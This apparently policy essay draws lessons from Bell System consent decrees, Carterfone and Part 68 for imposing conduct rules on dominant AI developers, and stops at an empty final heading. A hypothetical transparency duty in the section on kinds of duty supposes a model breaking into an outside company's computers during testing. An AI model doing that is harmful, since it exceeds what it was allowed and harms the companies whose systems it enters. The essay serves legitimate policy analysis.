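# Lessons from telecom consent decrees for imposing conduct rules on dominant AI developers

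## What a consent decree is, and what an AI developer might be ordered to do

A consent decree is a settlement that a court enters as its own judgment. A government sues a company, the two sides agree on what the company will do, and a judge signs the agreement, with no trial required. Unlike a company that breaks an ordinary contract, one that breaks a decree has disobeyed a court, and the court can hold it in contempt.

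The best-known American consent decree broke up the Bell System, the telephone group that American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) owned until 1984. Before and after that decree, governments in the United States and Britain tried negotiated promises, forced separation of business units and conditions on mergers. Few industries have so long a record of governments telling a dominant company how to behave and of how the company responded.

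Governments now face a similar problem with frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. David Lawrence calls telephony "a highly imperfect analogy that still yields useful insights" in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, which he wrote while he was policy director of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The analogy is imperfect mainly because an AI model produces content itself, while a telephone network carries what its users say.

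### From complaint to expiry

The process starts when the Justice Department or a group of state attorneys general files a complaint alleging that a company broke the antitrust laws. The company can fight or settle, and both sides have reasons to settle. The government may lose at trial, and the company worries about the lawsuits that would follow a defeat. Under the antitrust provisions of *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, a final judgment that a company broke the law counts as prima facie evidence (evidence that stands unless rebutted) when rivals or customers sue it later, but a consent judgment entered before any witness testifies does not. That exemption is valuable to the company because private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

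Federal settlements then go through a review that Congress created in the Tunney Act of 1974, after a scandal involving the conglomerate ITT. The Nixon administration had let ITT acquire the Hartford Fire Insurance Company in return for selling several smaller subsidiaries, and senators later heard accusations that ITT had offered to help pay for the 1972 Republican convention. The act requires the Justice Department to publish a proposed decree at least 60 days before it takes effect, along with a "competitive impact statement" that explains the case, the remedy and the alternatives the department considered. Anyone may comment, and the department must respond. The company must disclose its contacts with federal officials about the settlement, except those its lawyers of record had alone with the Justice Department. The judge must then decide whether the decree is "in the public interest",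 weighing its effect on competition, its enforcement terms, its duration and any ambiguity in its wording.

A case that ended in August 2026 tested how much protection this gives. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to buy its rival Juniper Networks for $14 billion, and the Justice Department sued because the two ranked second and third in the U.S. market for large organizations' wireless networks. The department's antitrust lawyers wanted HPE to sell a whole wireless business. HPE bypassed them and went to senior officials, who accepted the sale of a small product line with about 0.1 percent of the market and a license to some of Juniper's software. Twelve states and the District of Columbia intervened and gathered evidence for almost three months. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), Judge Casey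 Pitts agreed with them that HPE had failed to disclose lobbying contacts and that the department had failed to disclose alternatives it had considered.

Judge Pitts approved the decree anyway. A judge who refuses a settlement cannot write a better one, and the government may then lose at trial or drop the case. Pitts therefore compared the decree with those outcomes rather than with a blocked merger, and found a weak remedy better than a real chance of no remedy. *The Fatally Flawed HPE-Juniper Decision*, a reply in The Sling by a scholar he had cited, argues that the court misunderstood its role and blessed corruption. Even so, the review was unusually close. The *New York Times* called it the most significant courtroom vetting of a government antitrust settlement with a technology company in 30 years, according to Cooney (2026), *It's final! Judge says HPE's Juniper acquisition is complete*.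 Judicial review can expose a bad bargain, but the terms depend on the officials who negotiate them, so an AI developer that disliked the antitrust lawyers' demands could try HPE's route.

States can also win decrees of their own. Twelve of them, led by California, sued in July 2026 to stop Paramount's $81 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which the Justice Department had already cleared. They settled, and the judge found the decree a "fair, reasonable, and good faith approach" to the harms the states alleged (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner buyout*). The Tunney Act's procedure covers only decrees that the United States proposes, so it does not apply to decrees that states win on their own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so states could realistically obtain a decree against an AI developer.

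After entering a decree, the court keeps jurisdiction over it. The HPE decree's enforcement terms are typical. If HPE does not sell the product line in time, a trustee chosen by the government sells it. HPE files monthly compliance reports, and the government can ask the judge to compel performance, punish contempt and make HPE pay the costs. The decree expires after ten years, though the government has four more years to pursue earlier breaches. To end a decree sooner, a company must generally persuade the judge that the facts or the law have changed significantly. Rivals usually cannot enforce a government decree themselves and can only complain to the government, which matters a great deal when the decree requires a company to serve them.

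### Weaker and stronger ways to hold a company to its word

Companies also make binding or partly binding promises without a judge's approval. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, settles many of its cases through consent orders that its own commissioners approve. A regulator such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees telecommunications, can attach conditions to a license. A company can also make a public pledge.

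| Instrument | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|
| Consent decree | The federal or state government that sued, before the judge who entered it | Contempt, including fines that can mount until the company complies |
| FTC consent order | The federal government, through a suit in court | Civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation; each day of a continuing breach can count separately |
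| License condition | The regulator that granted the license | Fines, refusal to renew or, at the extreme, loss of the license |
| Voluntary pledge | Nobody directly | Reputation, and possibly an FTC case for deceiving consumers |

A license condition gives a regulator unusual leverage because the company will need the regulator's approval again. The United States does not license AI models, so regulators lack this leverage over AI developers unless Congress creates it or a developer needs some other approval.

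### Breaking a company up or telling it how to behave

A decree can contain two kinds of remedy. A structural remedy changes who owns or runs a business, typically through a forced sale. A conduct remedy, also called a behavioral remedy, leaves the company intact but requires or forbids certain conduct. For example, selling a cloud division would be a structural remedy, while promising to charge rivals the same price as the company's own division would be a conduct remedy.

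The Justice Department argued for a forced sale over conduct rules in its lawsuit over Google's advertising technology. Its *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2025) argues that conduct rules require a company "to act contrary to its economic incentives", so the company will look for ways around them for as long as they last. The brief quotes a 1961 Supreme Court opinion that an injunction "can hardly be detailed enough to cover in advance" every form misconduct might take. Outsiders also struggle to see inside software, and enforcement is slow. Even if the rules worked, judges and government lawyers would be running an industry, which they do badly. A sale removes the incentive to misbehave and the need for continued supervision.

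Some evidence supports this, though it comes from mergers. A retrospective by the economist John Kwoka, which Judge Pitts cited, found that conduct remedies were substantially less effective than forced sales at preventing price rises after a merger, but that neither generally prevented them.

Defenders of conduct rules argue that breakups are hard to carry out. Somebody has to buy the business, and the few companies that can afford it may raise antitrust problems of their own. Appeals also take years. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to order any sale of Google's advertising business, as Montoya (2026) explains in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. She had remarked during the case that conduct rules could start while an appeal was pending but a sale probably could not, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. A sale is also hard to reverse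 if the market changes, and it may destroy something useful, since companies often build their products, staff and computer systems as a single unit. Google added in its brief that the government's lead economist had conceded, under the judge's questioning, that well-crafted and properly enforced conduct rules would make a sale unnecessary. That concession doesn't settle the dispute, because the Justice Department's objection is that nobody can properly enforce such rules.

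Telephone history suggests that some conduct rules work better than others. In *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy* (2025), the former regulators Nuechterlein and Shelanski credit the duty to connect rival networks with making long-distance competition possible. They also judge the rule letting customers keep their numbers when they switched companies well worth its modest cost. They harshly criticize the rules, from 1996 onward, that forced local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals at regulated prices. Those rules led to a decade of litigation and weakened everyone's incentive to build, and competition eventually came from cable and wireless companies with their own networks. An outsider can check whether a company connects calls and lets customers keep their numbers, but the right price for a leased copper wire can be disputed endlessly.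 Many of the terms on which a developer might share an AI model seem likely to cause similar disputes.

### The layers of the AI industry

A remedy's effect would depend on which part of the industry it addresses. Chips are the bottom layer, and Nvidia is the dominant supplier. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, fill data centers with chips and rent out the computing power. Developers use that power to train models. Applications, such as chatbots and coding assistants, are the top layer. They reach a model through its API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send the model requests and receive its answers.

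As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest publicly available models, and Chinese companies lead among developers that let anyone download their models. The American leaders are closely tied to the cloud companies. Google is a cloud company and also designs its own AI chips. After OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025, Microsoft held a stake of about 27 percent in it. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which buys computing power from both. The FTC (2025) published a staff study of the partnerships between AI developers and the largest cloud companies.

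The worry is that a company strong in one layer will use that strength to win another. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, quotes Gail Slater, a former head of the Antitrust Division, on the danger that a dominant cloud provider "privileges its own AI products" through pricing or preferential access to computing power. Bologa also reports Justice Department inquiries into Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models. Lawrence sees the same pattern in the Bell System, which used its control of local lines, where competition was hard, to keep rivals out of telephone equipment, where they could easily have competed. Training a leading model is far more expensive than writing an application, so a developer could similarly use restrictive licenses or app stores to keep rivals out of applications.

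But that is a forecast, and no court has found that any company holds a monopoly in AI models. The US government has won two monopoly cases against Google, over internet search and advertising technology, but neither concerned a market for AI models. Customers can also use several models at once, which few telephone users in 1900 could do with rival networks.

The government can still obtain a decree without such a finding, since a company can settle before any court decides whether it broke the law. But the lack of a finding weakens the government's bargaining position, because a developer that expects to win at trial has little reason to sign. Mergers give the government an easier route to a decree, because the U.S. Code requires it to show only that a purchase may substantially lessen competition, not that a monopoly already exists. The HPE and Paramount decrees both began with mergers.

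### Three kinds of duty

The duties that governments might want to place on AI developers fall into three groups, and the telephone record bears on each differently.

An access duty requires a company to serve others fairly. Suppose a developer sells its own coding assistant and also sells API access to companies with competing assistants. The developer would have to give those competitors the same model, on the same day, at the same speed and on the same commercial terms as its own product team. Compliance would be hard to check, because a competitor sees only the model's answers and cannot easily tell a slower or weaker version of the model from a temporary drop in performance.

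A transparency duty requires a company to disclose information. A developer might have to report to a regulator, within a fixed number of days, any case in which its model broke into an outside company's computers during testing. The regulator can punish a late or false report fairly easily, provided it learns of the incident some other way.

A safety duty aims to prevent harm from the model itself. Lawrence gives the example of a model that tells users how to make weapons. A developer might have to maintain safeguards that block requests for help with a biological weapon, and let outside experts try to defeat them before each release. This duty fits antitrust law least well, because an antitrust decree has to address a harm to competition, and a company with no market power can also release a dangerous model.

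## The Bell System's settlements of 1913 and 1956

In the winter of 1913 to 1914, the Bell System made a voluntary pledge to the federal government and agreed to a consent decree. The pledge is better known, and the government released Bell from most of it within eight years. The decree covered only the Pacific Northwest, but its terms were much more exact.

The dispute went back to 1894, when the second of Bell's basic patents lapsed. About 6,000 independent telephone companies started up in the following years, and by 1907 they owned roughly half the country's telephones. Hundreds of towns had two unconnected systems, so customers of one could not call customers of the other. Theodore Vail, AT&T's president from 1907, wanted a single national network under public regulation. He told shareholders in 1910 that competition and regulation were "inconsistent with each other". Broadband Breakfast's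 *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* recounts how AT&T bought independents, refused to connect its remaining rivals, and took a stake of about 30 percent in Western Union, the dominant telegraph company.

### A letter and a decree

By 1913 AT&T faced an antitrust suit and a Postmaster General who wanted the government to own the telephone lines. On December 19, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury wrote to Attorney General James McReynolds that the company would sell its Western Union stake, let independent companies connect to its long-distance lines, and not buy competitors if the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), then the federal telephone regulator, objected. In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), President Wilson was delighted that the company would "volunteer to adjust the business to the conditions of competition". But in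 *Interview with George Perkins, December 1913* (1913), the businessman George Perkins complained that the government was disrupting a partnership between telephone and telegraph that had given the public cheap overnight telegrams.

The promises, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, required AT&T to give up little. Western Union had never been a serious rival in long-distance telephone service, so selling it did not weaken AT&T in that market. AT&T offered to connect independents' calls only between exchanges more than fifty miles apart, and it charged ten cents on top of the normal toll. The whole call had to travel over Bell wires, and an independent's customer could call a Bell customer but not the reverse. An independent company could therefore buy long-distance service from Bell but could not use the connection to build a rival long-distance network.

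The government's existing lawsuit, in federal court in Oregon, ended a few months later in a consent decree that named Kingsbury as a defendant. Bell's West Coast subsidiary, the Pacific company, had bought the independent exchange in Seattle and mixed its equipment with its own so thoroughly that the court thought separating them impracticable. The decree in *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* therefore imposed equal access, a duty to serve rivals on the same terms as the company's own business. Operators had to connect each long-distance caller to the company the caller named, and had to ask for a choice if the caller named none. Rival long-distance companies could station an employee to hear everything the operator said while handling calls. Pacific also had 90 days to sell its two-thirds holding in one of those rivals to a buyer the court approved.

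The listening employee was a clever safeguard because she sat at the exact point where Pacific could have cheated. A modern equivalent might be a log, open to competitors, that records which version of an AI model answered each request and how quickly. Kingsbury's letter gave rivals no similar way to monitor AT&T. Only the Attorney General could enforce the letter, and he could relax it without asking a judge.

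In 1914 the Attorney General's office let Bell buy an independent system in a town with competing networks. In 1917 the Justice Department allowed such purchases generally, provided that Bell sold the same number of telephones to independents somewhere else. Bell and the independents then traded towns, leaving more and more places with one company. Equal telephone counts were easy to check, but they did not help customers whose town had just lost its second network.

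### The Willis-Graham Act

In 1921, Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which exempted one telephone company's purchase of another from the antitrust laws if the ICC approved it. Between 1921 and 1934, the commission approved 271 of 274 applications.

*Monopoly Asserted*, from History of Computer Communications, reproduces AT&T's own figures showing the change. They are totals for each period, and AT&T's counting method varied slightly over the years.

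| Period | Rule on purchases | Telephones Bell bought | Telephones Bell sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1916 | Kingsbury Commitment, with exceptions | 89,045 | 32,766 |
| 1917–1920 | Buy one, sell one | 334,374 | 200,652 |
| 1921–1934 | ICC approval | 1,118,447 | 150,677 |

Bell bought roughly 80,000 telephones a year on average after the 1921 act, about the same as in the four years before, but its sales fell from about 50,000 a year to about 11,000. The act's main effect was to free Bell from having to sell telephones to offset those it bought. Independents were alarmed enough that AT&T wrote to their trade association in June 1922, saying it would buy companies only where the convenience of the public demanded it. The next year its purchases rose from about 26,000 telephones to about 125,000.

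Bell's share of American telephones rose from 64 percent in 1921 to 83 percent in 1939, when it also held 98 percent of long-distance wire. The exemption doesn't explain all of this rise. The telephones Bell bought after 1921 came to about 8 percent of the 1921 total, so much of the rise must have come from Bell's own growth. Many independents wanted to sell, although History of Computer Communications attributes this partly to Bell's earlier buying, which had left them in a weak position. Customers had also disliked needing two telephones. Most towns would probably have ended up with a single network anyway. But the exemption, with its easy approval test, removed the one law that might have preserved competition where it could have survived, such as in long distance.

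### The exemption AI developers want

AI developers are now asking for their own exemption so that they can agree to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial rivalry can produce a race to the bottom on safety. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet within as little as six months. Because a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, Amodei wanted the leading companies to coordinate a slower pace, with government mediation if possible and a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026).

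The legal worry is real. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement among competitors to limit output without listening to any justification for it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied this to four ways of arranging a pause after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

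- Each developer decides on its own to pause. This carries little risk, since the law requires an agreement.
- The developers sign a contract to pause together. This carries considerable risk, because a court could treat it as a plain restriction on output.
- Each developer separately hires the same auditor and promises to pause when anyone's model fails. The promises still link one company's output to another's results, but an independent auditor and objective tests might persuade a court to weigh the benefits.
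- A law or regulation orders the pause. Developers who obey it do not break antitrust law.

The companies need an exemption mainly because no government has ordered them to slow down. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described President Trump and Congress as in no hurry to act. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, though its language was then subject to further negotiation, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). An American waiver would also leave the companies exposed abroad, and they have nobody in Europe to ask for one, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026).

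FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made the most pointed objection, though he said he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He said he was alarmed when companies asked for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time. He argued that regulation would raise the cost of entering the market and the exemption would then let existing companies cooperate, so "everyone should be deeply suspicious" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep rivals out. Law360 described the companies' request to Congress and regulators as a broad exemption, which is hard to reconcile with the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

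Critics outside government made similar points. Karpf accepts that the race is dangerous but observes that a slowdown would suit Anthropic, which is winning the race and preparing to go public. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

Ferguson's suspicion is a fair description of what happened in telephones. Vail also had a public-spirited reason for seeking regulation and relief from competition, and by 1921 AT&T had both. The parallel is limited because a merger is permanent, while a waiver can expire, and developers who pause together remain separate companies that can compete again. Amodei's case is also about catastrophe rather than the waste and inconvenience that concerned Vail. But the 271 approvals suggest that the test for approval matters more than having an approver. A waiver that covered only named safety thresholds, ended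 on a fixed date and required the government to see every agreement would be much harder to abuse than one that let an agency approve whatever it found to be in the public interest. A legal duty to pause would be better still, because the government would decide the terms and the companies would have no reason to negotiate with each other.

Some lawyers doubt any exemption is necessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel or whether the antitrust agencies need to issue clearer guidance.

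On September 18, 2026, four consumers filed a class action in the Northern District of California, *Buist v. Anthropic*, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They rely almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. A day later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun working together several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies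 knew the risk.

The plaintiffs' difficulty is proving an agreement about pace. Competitors may lawfully watch each other and reach the same decision, and praising a rival's essay is not a contract. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs most, but only if those weeks of work concerned how fast to develop models rather than sharing safety tests. They must also show that they were harmed, presumably because paying subscribers got worse products than they would otherwise have had. Even so, the case exposes a drawback of voluntary safety promises, which look more like evidence of a conspiracy the more firmly competitors commit to each other in public.

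### The decree of 1956

The Justice Department sued the Bell System again in 1949. AT&T owned Western Electric, which made nearly all the equipment that the local Bell companies bought. The government wanted the court to make AT&T sell Western Electric and to split Western Electric into three competing companies. The consent decree that ended the case in January 1956 let AT&T keep Western Electric and imposed only conduct remedies. The main ones were:

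Bell had to license all 7,820 patents it already held, royalty-free, to anyone who applied. The exceptions were General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had patent-sharing agreements with Bell.

Bell also had to license patents it obtained later, but could charge a reasonable royalty. If Bell and an applicant could not agree on the amount, the court would set it. Bell could demand licenses to the applicant's patents in return, also for a reasonable royalty.

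A patent license alone often isn't enough to make a product, so Western Electric had to supply licensees with drawings and specifications for a reasonable charge.

AT&T could sell only regulated communications services, apart from work for the federal government and a few minor exceptions. Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment the Bell companies used. Such a ban on entering other markets is called a line-of-business restriction. The reasoning was that regulators could control Bell's prices if Bell sold only what they regulated.

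An outsider could check some of these clauses much more easily than others. It was easy to tell whether Bell charged a royalty or sold computers, but Bell and each applicant could disagree about what royalty was "reasonable". The ban on other businesses also had a drawback, since it kept the laboratory that had invented the transistor from selling transistors or computers on the open market.

The negotiations that led the government to accept the 1956 decree became a scandal. In 1959 the antitrust subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee, under Representative Emanuel Celler, reported on them. In June 1953 Attorney General Herbert Brownell had met AT&T's general counsel at a resort in West Virginia. According to the counsel's memorandum, Brownell suggested that AT&T look for practices that a court could forbid without real injury to its business. The Defense Department also urged Brownell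 not to break up the company, citing its military work. Its letter closely followed material AT&T had supplied. The subcommittee concluded that the decree had failed to serve the purposes of the antitrust laws.

The Tunney Act would expose only part of this today. AT&T would have to disclose its lobbying of the Defense Department, but the exemption for lawyers of record could still cover the conversation at the resort if the general counsel was a lawyer of record. AI developers also supply the military, so it is easy to imagine the Defense Department writing a letter on their behalf.

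### What happened to the freed patents

The economists Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer used the 1956 decree as a natural experiment. Bell had to open its patents on a single date, for reasons that had little to do with any particular patent's merits, so later changes in how inventors used the patents probably reflect the decree.

Inventors must cite the earlier patents on which their own build, so citations roughly measure follow-on invention. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) matched Bell patents with patents that Bell did not own, from the same year and technical field, that other inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit. If the two groups had similar prospects until then, the matched patents indicate how many citations Bell's would have received without the decree. The study excluded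 citations by Bell itself.

Free licensing raised follow-on invention by 17 percent, according to the 2017 working paper by Watzinger and colleagues. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. That fits the idea that a dominant company's patents mainly deter start-ups, which, unlike large companies, have no patents of their own to trade for access. The increase lasted, according to the published version, but it occurred only outside telecommunications.

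More than half of Bell's patents had their main uses outside telephones, partly because of its wartime research. A small electronics company could use a free Bell patent to make a product and sell it to customers Bell didn't control, but a telephone equipment maker with the same free license had almost nobody to sell to. The local Bell companies bought from Western Electric, and as Lawrence notes, Bell forbade its customers to attach other companies' equipment to its lines. As late as 1982, the local Bell companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric. Royalties were never the main obstacle in the telephone equipment market, so abolishing them changed little there.

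The 17 percent calls for caution, partly because citations measure patenting, which is only part of invention. The decree also both freed Bell's patents and promised companies outside telecommunications that Bell would not compete with them. Some of the increase may come from that promise, which would be an argument for line-of-business restrictions as well as licensing. The finding does not depend on Bell having kept everything secret before the decree. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) credits the decree with opening "a previously closed patent portfolio", but Bell had been licensing the transistor for a fee since 1952. The decree made licenses free and available to everyone.

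The lack of any gain in telecommunications is harder to dismiss, because the lawsuit was about that industry. The government had accused Bell of shutting competitors out of the equipment market, but it settled for a remedy that helped almost everyone except those competitors. They did not benefit because compulsory licensing fails when the licensor also controls the customers.

The effect of ordering an AI developer to license its model would therefore depend on where the licensees sell. Suppose a court ordered a developer that also owned the leading office software to license its model to competing writing assistants. If the developer could keep those assistants out of its office software, they would have few customers despite the license. The same license might be very useful to a small company making software for hospitals, a market the developer did not control. To help the writing assistants,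 the order would also have to make the developer give them access to the office software or divest it.

Bell could not take back a patent once it was free, or make it work less well for a competitor. A developer that provides its model through an API can cut off access, slow the service or change the model. The closest thing to a freed patent would be the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which a licensee could run on its own computers. Licensing the weights would help competition more, but nobody could recall them if the model turned out to be dangerous.

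## Carterfone: testing a safety reason for refusing access

The free patents of 1956 did little for companies that wanted to sell telephones, because Bell did not let customers attach them. AT&T's tariff, the list of prices and rules it filed with regulators, barred any device "not furnished by the telephone company", and AT&T could cut off customers who attached one. The stated reason was safety, since telephones send electrical signals into the line and a faulty one could injure a worker or disrupt other people's calls. State regulators and later the FCC accepted this for decades. But the ban also preserved Bell's monopoly over telephones after Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired, as the Second Circuit appeals court in New York pointed out in *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983). Regulators therefore had to work out whether the safety reason was real.

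### The muffler and the cradle

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone to keep people nearby from overhearing the speaker. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and customers had used more than 125,000 of them. AT&T told sellers and users that its tariff banned the device. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948 and waited seven years for a decision. The FCC found that the cup did no physical damage to Bell's equipment but upheld the ban because the cup could make a voice up to 13 decibels quieter and somewhat distorted.

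The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956). The muffling affected only the two people on the call, and AT&T did not object to speakers getting the same effect by cupping a hand over the mouthpiece. The court held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". In a footnote, it called the procedure inherently unfair. Bell could sell a device until the FCC stopped it, but a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission, so every delay favored Bell.

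The FCC then ordered AT&T to permit any harmless device. AT&T revised its tariff to allow some devices, but still banned any that needed a direct electrical connection or linked the telephone line to another communications system.

The Carterfone was a link of that kind, designed by Dallas inventor Thomas Carter to connect telephone callers with people using mobile radios. An operator placed an ordinary telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle, and the device passed voices between the two systems without a wire connecting them. Carter sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966. The telephone companies warned customers that they could face penalties for using one. Carter sued under the antitrust laws, and the court sent the dispute to the FCC.

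Bernard Strassburg, the FCC official in charge of telephone regulation, insisted that AT&T explain exactly how the device would damage the network, according to the economic historian Peter Temin. Showing that Carterfone users might be inconvenienced was not enough. AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the system because it was responsible for the whole, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete.

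The FCC rejected both arguments in its decision, *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968). It said AT&T could set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network improved, and manufacturers would have to keep up. The FCC's hearing examiner had found the Carterfone harmless but wanted to keep a general ban, fearing "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network". The commissioners saw no evidence that this risk was substantial. They struck down the ban for every device because it covered harmless and harmful ones alike. AT&T may not have known the Carterfone was harmless, but the commissioners did not accept that as an excuse, because the company had banned the device without regard to its effects.

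### AT&T's protective device

The FCC had invited AT&T to write technical standards. AT&T instead filed a new tariff in October 1968 that let customers attach other companies' equipment only through a "protective connecting arrangement", a box that AT&T supplied, installed and maintained at the customer's expense. Customers also had to use AT&T's equipment for dialing.

The FCC let the tariff take effect in January 1969 without approving it and planned informal technical conferences to sort out the details, but none had taken place by August. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson, who had written the Carterfone decision, dissented from the FCC's *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1969). He warned that regulated companies can use a slow regulator "to hold off competition until they have had sufficient opportunity to adapt".

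The hazard was real. A panel of experts examined it for the FCC in the National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) and concluded that several things could harm the network. The panel accepted the boxes as a safeguard, but thought a certification program could also work if a regulatory agency ran it. AT&T's own planners had also considered technical standards feasible, but worried that AT&T would face antitrust trouble if it judged its competitors' products. That concern was sensible, and it was a good argument for an outside certifier. But in 1973 AT&T's chairman, John deButts, publicly opposed certification altogether.

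The best evidence against the boxes came from comparisons. Two hotels in Atlanta used the same brand of switchboard, but only the one that bought it from the manufacturer instead of leasing it from AT&T needed a box. State regulators studied 1,523 cases of equipment trouble in 1973 and concluded that customers' own equipment had harmed telephone service. Five weeks later the FCC reported finding no statistically meaningful difference in the data between customers' equipment and the telephone companies', according to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*. Looking only at faults in customers' equipment had made it seem more dangerous than it was.

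AT&T's staff knew that their case was weak. In 1971, one of its representatives on an FCC advisory committee apparently wrote an internal report with the heading "A Credibility Gap Exists", observing that telephone companies found it virtually impossible to cite cases of harm. Earlier, an internal task force had called the proposed box redundant and an "economic barrier" to people who wanted to buy their own equipment.

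Litton, which sold business telephone systems, argued that the required connecting box alone cost more than renting a home telephone from AT&T. Litton left the market in 1974 and sued. The jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith and awarded about $92 million, which the law tripled. The appeals court upheld the verdict, though it had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to Litton. AT&T blamed Litton's failure on weak products and a bribery scandal. When General Dynamics brought a similar case, Judge Nordberg let AT&T dispute again the issues it had lost against Litton.

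Judge Harold Greene reached a similar view of the boxes in the antitrust case that later broke up the Bell System. His 1981 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co*, covered only the government's evidence, which AT&T could still rebut. He found that the potential harms did not appear substantial enough to justify so anticompetitive a practice. A hazard could therefore justify the restriction only if the restriction was proportionate to it.

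The ban also had a purpose unrelated to safety. State regulators kept basic home service cheap partly by letting telephone companies overcharge for business equipment, and competition threatened that income. This concern was legitimate, but regulators could address it openly. In *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the Fourth Circuit pointed out that states could instead raise the rates businesses paid for their lines.

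### Part 68

In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration program known as Part 68, after its place in the agency's rules. Registered equipment no longer needed a box. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) lists the harms that the program was meant to prevent:

- electrical hazards to telephone company workers
- damage to telephone company equipment
- malfunction of the company's billing equipment
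- worse service for anyone other than the people on the call

The last item follows the Hush-A-Phone ruling because it lets people reduce the quality of their own calls. The FCC left the quality of telephones to consumer protection law and the market.

The FCC published technical limits for the listed harms, such as how strong a signal a device could send down the line. Manufacturers had to show that a model met these limits, and the FCC reviewed the applications itself because no private laboratory seemed to have the expertise. Once a model was registered, telephone companies had to let customers connect it with a standard plug and jack. Registration was optional, but customers still needed a box to connect an unregistered model.

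The FCC did not know enough to write the limits itself, so it based them largely on the telephone companies' internal standards. This was less risky because AT&T no longer decided whose equipment met the limits and the program covered AT&T's own equipment, although it exempted most of what was already in use. The government later tried to prove that, once the limits were going to apply to Bell's own equipment, AT&T asked the FCC to relax standards that AT&T itself had proposed. Greene could not base liability on this, because it concerned what AT&T had told a regulator. But if the allegation was true, it suggests that AT&T had never thought such strict limits necessary.

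Court challenges delayed the program until 1977, and the FCC did not settle the rules for business systems until 1978. Customers therefore waited about a decade after Carterfone to attach their own equipment freely.

Before the registration program, Western Electric made almost all the telephone equipment that customers used. By 2000, according to the FCC, many suppliers sold basic telephones at extremely low prices, and new products included computer modems and equipment for people with disabilities. Answering machines had been on sale before the program, but AT&T had required a protective box for them. Modems had needed boxes too, with more than 10,000 in use by January 1972. Registration let manufacturers build the protective circuits into their products. The FCC was describing the success of its own program, and cheaper electronics and the breakup of the Bell System surely helped as well.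 Still, registration removed the cost of the box, which only AT&T's competitors had to pay.

The program's main weakness was that it was slow. Changing a technical limit meant changing a federal regulation, so the FCC had to grant waivers for new technology, such as equipment for high-speed internet over telephone lines. In 2000 it decided to let industry set the technical limits and to leave most equipment approval to private certifiers and manufacturers. It kept the final say over disputes, as it explained in *Common carrier services* (2001).

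### Applying the method to a restricted AI model

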